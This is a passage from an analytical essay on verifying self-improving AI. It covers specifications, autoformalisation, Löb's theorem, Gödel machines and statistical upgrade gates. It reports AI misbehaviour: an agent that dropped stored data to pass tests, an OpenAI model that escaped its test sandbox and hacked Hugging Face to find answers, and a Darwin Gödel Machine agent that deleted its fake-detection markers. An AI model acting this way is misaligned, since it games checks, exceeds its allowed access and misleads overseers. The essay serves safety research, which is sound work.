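None of these projects measured how the effort needed for proof rises as one system grows, which is what the exponent a describes. The LessWrong post *please measure verification burden* calls for this kind of measurement, for example in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It criticizes estimates of human effort for relying on anecdotes and having very wide margins of error. Until someone measures this, we have to use the value near 2 from the human-written proofs.

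The lf-lean results suggest that structure matters even more when an AI writes the proofs. When each added dependency makes success three times rarer, the number of attempts needed rises exponentially, and no steady growth in capacity can keep up. Proving one statement at a time made the effort roughly proportional to the number of statements, so a was close to 1. Later models may manage more than nine dependencies at once, but that alone would not stop the number of attempts from rising exponentially.

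A cut in the cost of proof is also a one-time gain unless the cost keeps falling. If Theorem's factor of 350 is right and a is 2, a system can grow about 19-fold before its growth cancels the saving, since 19² is about 350. A system that doubles in size every six months would reach that point in just over two years. If a is 1, it can grow 350-fold, which would take a little over four years.

The doubling time of checking capacity, t, is even harder to estimate. If agents could do 95% of Category's proof a year after people did it by hand, human effort would have fallen 20-fold in that year, halving about every 2.8 months. If a is 2, checking would then keep pace with a system whose size doubled no faster than every 5.6 months. But these figures rest on a company's guess about a single proof.

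Human hours are also a poor basis for forecasting t because they can't fall below zero. Aria's proofs already needed no expert help, so capacity can grow further only if models use fewer tokens per proof or have more computing power. The jump from one theorem in eight to all 318 has a similar limit, because the test can't measure progress beyond 100%. A useful series would record how much computation successive models need for the same proofs.

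Some human work has not shrunk in the same way. The Signal project has 26,000 trusted lines, about three times as many as seL4 has lines of C code. Other projects can reuse the processor description, but each new program needs its own specification.

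## Can anyone write a specification for better reasoning?

Even a sorting routine is easy to specify badly. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser lists five conditions that a correct sort must meet:

1. The output is a list of whole numbers.
2. It has the same length as the input.
3. It is in ascending order.
4. Every number in it also occurs in the input.
5. Each number occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

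A wrong program can pass until the last condition is in place. For the input 1, 0, 1, the right answer is 0, 1, 1. For each incomplete set of conditions, the table gives a wrong answer that would pass.

| Conditions required | A wrong program that passes | Its output for 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always returns an empty list | nothing |
| 1–2 | Returns the input unchanged | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1–3 | Counts up from zero | 0, 1, 2 |
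| 1–4 | Puts the largest number last and the smallest everywhere else | 0, 0, 1 |

Heiser doesn't try to write the fifth condition formally, because he is sure he would get it wrong. Even the full list of conditions covers only sorting plain numbers. People who sort invoices by date may also expect invoices from the same day to stay in their original order. Merge sort normally keeps that order, but many other fast sorting methods don't.

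A specification can also be too strict and forbid something the user wanted. According to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), no program can check that a formula matches a user's intention, because only the user knows it.

### When the old version is the specification

An upgrade meant only to make a program faster needs no list of conditions, because the old program can serve as the specification. The new version must return exactly what the old one returned for every input. This preserves the order of same-day invoices even if nobody thought to mention it, but it also preserves the old version's bugs.

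Theorem automates this with specification generators, which are programs that read a piece of code and write the theorem that any correct replacement must satisfy. The company's tool did this in the lf-lean project. People review the generator once, and it can then write specifications for any number of programs. The company argues that the same approach suits other changes that preserve behaviour, such as optimising or reorganising code. For these changes, the amount of work people do on specifications can stay constant as the system grows.

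Defining "equivalent" still took some care. Strict equality was too narrow, because identical definitions in different files don't count as equal. A common looser definition requires only a reversible mapping, but by that standard all true statements are equivalent. "True" would then be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", as long as the compiler was correct. Theorem's definition therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. A mistake in this definition would affect every specification the generator writes, so its review has to be very thorough.

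An upgrade can also change some behaviour and preserve only the property that matters. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file compression program written in Lean. A theorem guarantees that compressing any file and then decompressing it gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds and a version written in Rust took 5.77 seconds, though other libraries were faster than both.

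That theorem would also hold for a program that left every file at its original size, so the agents needed benchmarks to tell whether a change was an improvement. Benchmarks can mislead too. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) describes a verified database engine that is correct on every database but gets some of its speed from the benchmark's row numbering.

### What could "better" mean?

An upgrade meant to improve reasoning has to give different answers, at least where the old ones were wrong. A gate that required identical behaviour would reject every such improvement. The gate needs another definition of "better", but the obvious definitions are all incomplete.

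One possible specification is a score on problems with known answers. "The new version must solve more of these 10,000 problems than the old one" is precise, and the gate can check it by running both versions. But a system that had memorised the answers would get full marks. Fresh problems prevent that, though the score still covers only problems that somebody can mark, and one reason to improve a system's reasoning is to solve problems that nobody can solve yet.

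Calibration measures whether a system's confidence matches its record. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On its own this is a poor target. If half the statements in a test are true, a system that gives every statement a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score corrects for this by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25. A system that is 90% confident in its answers and right nine times in ten scores

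0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

This again requires known outcomes, and a good average can hide overconfidence on the few questions that matter most.

Consistency is easier to test because it needs no answer key. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (2026) describes a plan to test AI judges for properties that any correct judge must have, such as giving stable verdicts when the input changes slightly. A judge that fails is unreliable, but passing doesn't show that a judge is useful, since one that gives every essay the same mark would also be stable.

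Alternatively, a gate could require only that the new version does no harm, rather than that it improves. But a system that never answers would pass, and someone would still have to define harm.

Formal mathematics comes closest to an exact definition of better reasoning. There, a new version of a system is better if it can prove everything the old one could and something more. Nobody knows how to prove this about a large network's weights, but a system can guarantee that it still proves everything the old version could by keeping that version as a fallback. It runs the new version for a fixed time, then runs the old one if the proof checker hasn't accepted a proof. This takes some extra time, but it works because the checker reliably tests whether a proof is valid. In most other fields, the system has no equally reliable way to choose between the old answer and the new one.

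### The database that stopped storing data

Gaps in a specification matter more when an AI searches hard for ways to satisfy it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and looks it up by that name. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its data by a predictable rule, so the new version kept only the starting number and recalculated each value when it was requested.

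Krentsel and colleagues identify two faults. The requirements never stated that the database must keep whatever its users supply, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to write this down. They use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they write. The test data also followed a rule that real users' data does not, which is an example of what they call the "model gap", the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones. A formal proof would have closed neither gap, because the new version did meet the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

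In another of their cases, an optimiser worked on a type of neural network that divides its work among many "experts". It improved its load-balancing score by sending some experts no work.

Both gaps can be closed for a small, fixed task. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and its output should always be the sum, modulo 256. Even then, the specification covers only the arithmetic, not timing or power consumption. For open-ended systems, people often recognise a bad outcome only when they see it. A company may not realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Extra AI reviewers don't solve this if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

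This adds a second condition to the pace condition, which covers only the amount of checking. A more capable system can find omissions in a specification that its predecessor missed, so a specification good enough for one version may not be for the next.

### Cheap proofs move the bottleneck

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, assumptions and models of the program. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expertise in these areas, but they also cite measurements from several research groups.

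Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide what "correct" means. It could mean that the queue never corrupts memory, or that items leave in the order they arrived. Someone also has to decide whether the proof may assume that the computer never runs out of memory.

AI models can write specifications too, but much less reliably than a proof checker checks proofs. One agent produced Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5% of the time, so roughly a third of those that compiled were wrong. If a specification needed ten statements that compiled and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 2% of the time. In a separate study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults.

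Tolmach and Klaus also show how a small slip can make a false statement provable. In one test, an AI translator received the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, though the correct value is 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim had a valid proof.

Aria, the system that proved all the lemmas of Iris, could guard against altered statements because people had already written the lemmas. When an upgrade to an AI is a new way of reasoning, there may be no earlier statement to compare with.

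### Can an AI translate intentions faithfully?

Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in the formal language Lean. One bound in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

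Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but say it doesn't establish the written argument. That difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but an upgrade gate only requires the theorem to be true, which any valid proof can show. A mistranslation is dangerous to the gate when it changes the theorem's statement.

Such errors can be hard to notice. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are both provable, so Lean would accept a proof of either one, even if the user had meant the other. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta relied mainly on other AIs to check that the translations were faithful. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but a Lean user who examined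 the book could not find a statement without a fatal error.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can detect every text that has no faithful translation. In their example, n is the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, r = 1/(n + 1), and the claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but n may not exist. For instance, the equation x + y = n has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n. A Lean function that finds the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation makes n equal to 0, and Lean accepts the claim.

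Deciding in every case whether there is an n with no solution is harder than the halting problem. A program with a device that solved the halting problem could test any single n by checking whether a search for solutions ever stops. But if every n had a solution, the program would keep testing numbers forever.

The theorem assumes a translator that must handle every text and refuse exactly those that refer to nothing. As with Rice's theorem, a gate can avoid this limit by being stricter. It can require a proof that n exists before it accepts the definition, though it will then reject some good definitions. A stricter gate doesn't help when the AI translates a clear sentence into the wrong formula, or when the sentence is ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a sentence can have several translations that are all faithful to its wording.

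### Checking one's own reading of the rules

A system that follows written principles may try to verify that it has understood them. Young (2026) proves in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* that a simplified version of this task is NP-complete. In this version, each ambiguous term has exactly two possible meanings, and a list of constraints rules out some combinations of meanings. The system must determine whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

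In Young's example, the principles are to be helpful, to be honest and to protect privacy. "Helpful" could mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- giving users what they request is incompatible with not recording conversations;
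- actively correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests.

Five of the eight combinations satisfy both, so the principles pass the test. But the test doesn't identify which of the five readings the authors intended. Young's problem is whether a consistent reading exists, and a system can find one and still misunderstand its instructions.

The computational barrier is also weaker than it sounds. Sets of rules that each link only two terms, as in this example, are easy to solve at any size. The hardness proof relies on rules that link three terms, and CDCL solvers often handle very large sets of those. Young suggests that a system which answers complex questions quickly can't be verifying its interpretation completely. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a system could answer a particular question quickly and still have verified its interpretation completely.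 The paper also assumes that someone has already listed every ambiguous term, its possible meanings and the rules connecting them. For real instructions, writing that list is probably harder than solving the rules.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees about an AI without specifying how it should reason. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Omohundro. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

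The world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens after the AI acts. A sorting routine's specification covers only its input and output, but whether medical advice harms someone depends on the patient's body, other drugs and what the patient does next. The verifier can check the AI's outputs without analyzing how the AI produced them, so the same specification could still apply after an upgrade that completely changed the AI's reasoning.

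Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything humans might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. Harm is much harder to define because people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

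Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, this guarantees only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The formula shows how accurate the model must be, but someone still has to find a trustworthy value for ε.

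They also argue that if AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but such a model might be as opaque as the AI. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially in models of people. They suggest modelling a range of possible human behaviour and proving that the AI is safe for all of it. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but leaves fewer actions the verifier can approve.

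Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Krentsel and colleagues would agree that explicit assumptions help, but point out that a formal description of the world is itself a model, so a proof within it can't show that it includes everything important. The two positions are compatible as long as the guarantee is understood to depend on the model's assumptions.

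Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that a learned world model can be unsafe even if its predictions are accurate, since errors in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model and build a simpler symbolic version alongside it for formal analysis. Such a system would also need to check each update to its world model, because a mistaken one could make dangerous actions look safe.

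### Proving narrow properties instead

A more modest gate would require proof of only a few safety properties and use tests to check for better reasoning. It might require proof that the new version can't alter the gate, read the proof checker's private data or open a network connection. These are level 3 specifications in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, and engineers already write similar ones for aircraft controllers, robots and medical devices.

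Such properties mostly concern the software around the neural network, so a verified kernel like seL4 can help enforce them whatever the network's weights are. Lorica (2026) similarly points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that telling an agent not to use a sensitive system is weaker than removing its credentials.

The proofs still depend on correct assumptions about the environment. In July 2026 an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment its evaluators thought was isolated. Krentsel and colleagues recount that it exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A proof that assumed isolation would have been worthless. Trying to verify the package software might have exposed the flaw, but only if someone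 had realised that the model's isolation depended on that software.

A system that can't open a network connection can still reason badly, or reason well towards the wrong ends, and its users can act on its advice. As the answers it is allowed to give become more useful, they account for more of its influence, and the proofs cover a smaller share of the harm it could do.

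## Do guarantees carry over from one upgrade to the next?

Each upgrade to a self-improving system must pass a check, and each accepted version proposes the next. A guarantee about a single upgrade is therefore worth little unless it holds over a long series of them. Under some conditions, a proof can keep a guarantee equally strong through any number of upgrades, but statistical tests leave a small risk each time, and these risks add up.

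### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that runs two programs at once, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and a utility function, which scores how well the machine does over its remaining life. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even change the utility function, if the change is better according to the old one.

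Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the machine compares each rewrite with everything it might find later. Suppose it could double its speed now, but only by giving up a rewrite it would find in an hour that triples its speed. If the later rewrite is worth the wait, the claim that switching now is better is false, and a consistent set of axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber gives the same answer to the worry that later changes might do damage. Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof must account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible.

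Nobody has built a Gödel machine at scale, partly because nobody has the axioms it would need. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one setting may confuse the agent in another. No known axioms about large language models would settle the question.

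The search is also very slow. The initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 50^20, so finding the proof takes about 10^34 times as long as running that program. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a technical sense because this factor stays the same however hard the theorem is. The machine may later speed up its own searcher, but only after it finds a proof. Language models that write proofs could help a great deal with the search, but they don't supply the missing axioms.

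### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. For any such system T and any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P".

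1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of P.
2. T can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is L.
4. T therefore proves L and, by step 1, P.

So T can prove that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only when it can already prove the statement. If T could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be trustworthy, it would also prove 0 = 1.

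In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI that acts only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe. The AI wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will meet situations the AI hasn't foreseen. It must instead prove in T that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if it already proves that action safe. A proof for all actions would therefore make every action provably safe, including disastrous ones. As a result, the AI can't use this method to approve a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own.

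The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the reason to expect this is that the machine will have proved them good. A proof of the speedup's value would therefore need to rely on some other benefit, such as more computing time for the machine's other work.

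An AI can get around this obstacle by reasoning in a stronger formal system than its successor. An AI that reasons in T plus the axiom "T's proofs are trustworthy" can approve a successor that reasons in T. Each successor must use a weaker system than the one before, so an AI that starts with ten such axioms, each covering the system below it, can approve only ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this limit, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that comes to treat its own future judgements as reliable, though it needs far too much computation to be practical.

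The simplest response is to keep the same proof checker and leave the decision to trust it to someone outside the system. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it doesn't make T's proofs less reliable. If T's theorems are true and every version must submit its proofs to the same checker, the checker will never accept a proof of a false statement, however many upgrades there are. People who rely on Lean already accept its rules without a proof in Lean that the rules are sound. However, the system can't approve a change to the checker's rules by itself.

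### A compiler that compiles itself

A correct compiler, such as CompCert, translates programs without changing their behavior. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source code. Let s be the source code of a compiler that engineers have proved correct, and let C0 be a correct compiler in executable form.

- C0 translates s into a new compiler, C1. Because C0 is correct, C1 behaves as s says, and s describes a correct compiler. So C1 is correct.
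- C1 translates s into C2, and the same argument shows that C2 is correct.

By induction, the thousandth compiler is as trustworthy as the first. An error in the theorem's assumptions could still make all of them wrong, but this single risk doesn't grow with each round. Löb's theorem causes no difficulty because the argument relies only on what a translated program does, not on what a later version proves.

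CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, which produced machine code and a theorem about that code. CompCert can't compile itself, because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's language.

Self-compilation alone soon stops improving the compiler. C1 and C2 behave identically, so if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, they translate s into exactly the same code, and C3 is a copy of C2. Further progress requires a change to the source, such as a new optimisation, and a proof that the new source is correct. A compiler could also search many possible translations for the fastest, and use any speed it gains to search further. The original theorem can cover that search, since it allows any translation that behaves correctly.

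This freedom could let a compiler that serves many customers encode one customer's secret code in the instructions it chooses for another customer's program, while still translating every program correctly. The compiler could also leak the secret code through its response time. To rule out both leaks, the specification has to require that the compiler's choices and timing depend only on information that need not stay secret.

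Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how a fault can pass down the same chain. An attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a backdoor whenever it translates the login program.
2. Change it again so that it adds both changes whenever it translates a compiler.
3. Compile this source and install the result.
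4. Restore the original source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the installed one contains the backdoor. Someone who reviewed each new version's source would never find it. An AI whose first gate contained a hidden fault could pass the fault on in the same way. CakeML's theorem is about the machine code itself, so it protects against this attack as long as nobody has tampered with the proof assistant or the computer running it.

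### How small risks add up

Suppose a gate relies on tests, and each upgrade it accepts has a probability e of being bad, independently of the others. The probability that one upgrade is good is 1 − e, and the probability that n upgrades are all good is (1 − e)^n. The probability of at least one bad upgrade is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each upgrade has a probability e = 0.001 of being bad, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one bad upgrade in n = 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000 upgrades it is over 99%. To keep it at 1% for 1,000 upgrades, e would have to be about one in 100,000. Errors may not be independent, but even then the probability of at least one bad upgrade can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

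With a constant e, a bad upgrade eventually becomes almost certain. To keep the total risk below a fixed limit forever, a designer has to make the gate stricter over time, fast enough for the error probabilities to have a finite sum. The probabilities 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on don't shrink fast enough, although their sum is still only 0.075 after a thousand upgrades. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, allow the kth test an error probability of δ/[k(k + 1)], where δ is the total risk. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the sum after n tests is

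δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)),

which is always less than δ. If δ is 5%, the first test may err with a probability of 2.5%, the tenth with 0.045% and the thousandth with about five in 100 million.

Stricter tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose an upgrade raises the success rate by two percentage points, and the gate should have a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. A formula from Wu and colleagues gives about 59,000 test tasks for the first test and about 158,000 for the thousandth, which is less than three times as many. The size of the improvement matters more, because detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many tasks. A mature system that finds only small improvements would therefore need a very large number of tasks to confirm each one.

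Looser tests for accepting upgrades often let through changes that don't help. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program tuned a numerical method over 40 rounds and adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, though some of these changes were harmless.

A designer can also limit the share of accepted upgrades that are bad, instead of the probability of ever accepting one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tests this approach on AI agents that revise their own prompts, tools and other software. When a gate accepted every update that scored higher, 45.59% of the accepted updates were inferior, compared with 2.78% for the paper's gate. The paper's gate also led to higher final scores than other statistical gates, because each accepted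 update increases the error allowance for later tests.

Accepting a 5% rate of bad upgrades suits changes that are easy to reverse. But at that rate, a thousand accepted upgrades would include fifty bad ones, and if one of them damages the gate, later test results can't be relied on. Gao and colleagues' guarantee also ignores losses smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, twenty updates could each lower performance by half a point without counting as errors.

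### When a strict gate stops progress

Scrivens asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept improvements forever. The answer depends on how the gate tells good changes from bad ones. For a classifier that judges by features both kinds share, the probability of accepting a good change is at most C·δ^β, where δ is the probability of accepting a bad one, C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δ for the nth change shrinks in proportion to 1/n^p, with p greater than 1, the total risk is finite. Under fairly mild assumptions, the probabilities of accepting good changes then also have a finite sum, so the system almost certainly stops improving at some point.

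An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the classifier scores each change, and the scores of good and bad changes form two bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. If the gate follows Wu and colleagues' schedule with a total risk of 5%, the best possible classifier accepts about 17% of good changes in the first round, 1% in the tenth and eight in a million in the thousandth. Even if every proposed change were good, the classifier would accept fewer than one in total, on average.

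Some schedules avoid this outcome. Error probabilities proportional to 1/(n ln² n) have a finite sum but shrink so slowly that the gate may keep accepting improvements forever. However, these improvements accumulate very slowly. Scrivens calculates that even the best classifier on a fixed risk budget would accept fewer than three times as many good changes from a million proposals as from 10,000.

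The limit matters little for a system that will consider only about a hundred upgrades, and it disappears if the features completely separate good changes from bad ones. The limit also depends on the two curves staying fixed. Wu and colleagues' gate can run more tests on each candidate, which in effect moves the curves apart, so the gate can become stricter without rejecting nearly everything. Scrivens's result is most worrying for faults that extra tests would not reveal.

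Scrivens's alternative is to accept new weights only if they are close enough to weights already known to be safe. If moving the weights by one unit changes the behaviour by at most L, and the system has a safety margin of m, then every move shorter than m/L is safe, and the verifier never accepts an unsafe change. But with a value of L that Scrivens can prove, the safe region within that distance has room for only about 3.5 small training steps for GPT-2 and 2.3 for a model with seven billion parameters. The verifier could accept any number of changes inside that region, but the system would stay close to where it started. To go further, the verifier must establish that a new starting point is safe, which is the demanding check that the method was meant to avoid.

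### A rising score that hides a decline

Even a gate that measures perfectly can let a system get worse. Proposition 2 of Moser and colleagues concerns a benchmark that counts only correct answers given within a time limit, while the true score also counts late ones. The table applies their construction to ten tasks.

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
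|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each upgrade speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because it stops before the late answers arrive. It accepts all five upgrades, and the true score falls by half.

These upgrades involve no deception, and the gate makes no errors about what it measures, so e is zero in the formula for accumulated risk. More test tasks of the same kind would only increase confidence in the gate's results. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically checking the system with a longer limit, which would reveal the missing answers. They leave open how far a system could decline between checks if its proposals adapted to the timetable.

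### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known working descendant of Schmidhuber's design, relies entirely on tests. It starts with a simple coding agent made up of a fixed language model and software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent reads records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and moving to larger sets if it does well.

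After 80 rounds, the agents' success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

The requirement for keeping a new agent is very loose. Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, and any agent in the archive can become the parent of a new one. This makes a single mistake less damaging. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and the system could also have branched from an earlier version. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder.

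Choosing the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates progress. An agent that solves half of all tasks will often score six points too high or too low on a sample of 60. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

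But most of the improvement was real. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never been tested on. With a newer language model, its improved software raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues recorded an agent gaming its measure. The language model sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool, including invented test results. To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to the log of each real tool use, then checked whether the model's own text imitated them. They scored agents on how well they prevented such fakes. One agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector no longer had any markers to find. Another agent made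 real progress and scored 1.67, so a gate based on the score would have selected the agent that cheated. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and gaming was more common when they did not.

Later systems changed how the search chooses agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, since an upgrade's value includes the upgrades it leads to. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's inventors proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of each line would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from a limited number of descendants.

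Other successors let more of the system change. The original Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the procedure for choosing what an agent should improve, but *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure modifiable. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang include in their review, evolves the evaluators alongside the agents. That could keep the tests demanding as the agents improve, but the guarantees that Wu and colleagues prove do not cover such a system. Their theorem holds only while no upgrade can rewrite the evaluator or the record of how much risk the gate has used. They require a separate argument for any change to either.

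## How much can testing show about rare failures?

Tests can measure a system's average performance with fairly little effort, but rare failures hardly affect an average. A fault that appears once in a million tasks lowers the success rate by only 0.0001 percentage points, yet it causes about ten failures a day in a system that handles ten million tasks daily.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on each use with an unknown probability p, and it has passed n independent tests without a failure. The probability of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which such a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke, set this equal to 5%:

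(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three".

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Time at one test a second |
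|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A program that fails at a rate of 3/n still passes all n tests one time in twenty. If a system proposes 1,000 upgrades that bad, about 50 will pass. The tests also reject many good upgrades. If the limit is one failure in a million uses, an upgrade that fails once in two million has a 22% chance of passing the three million tests.

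The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs have the same mix as in real use, and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Software that must almost never fail

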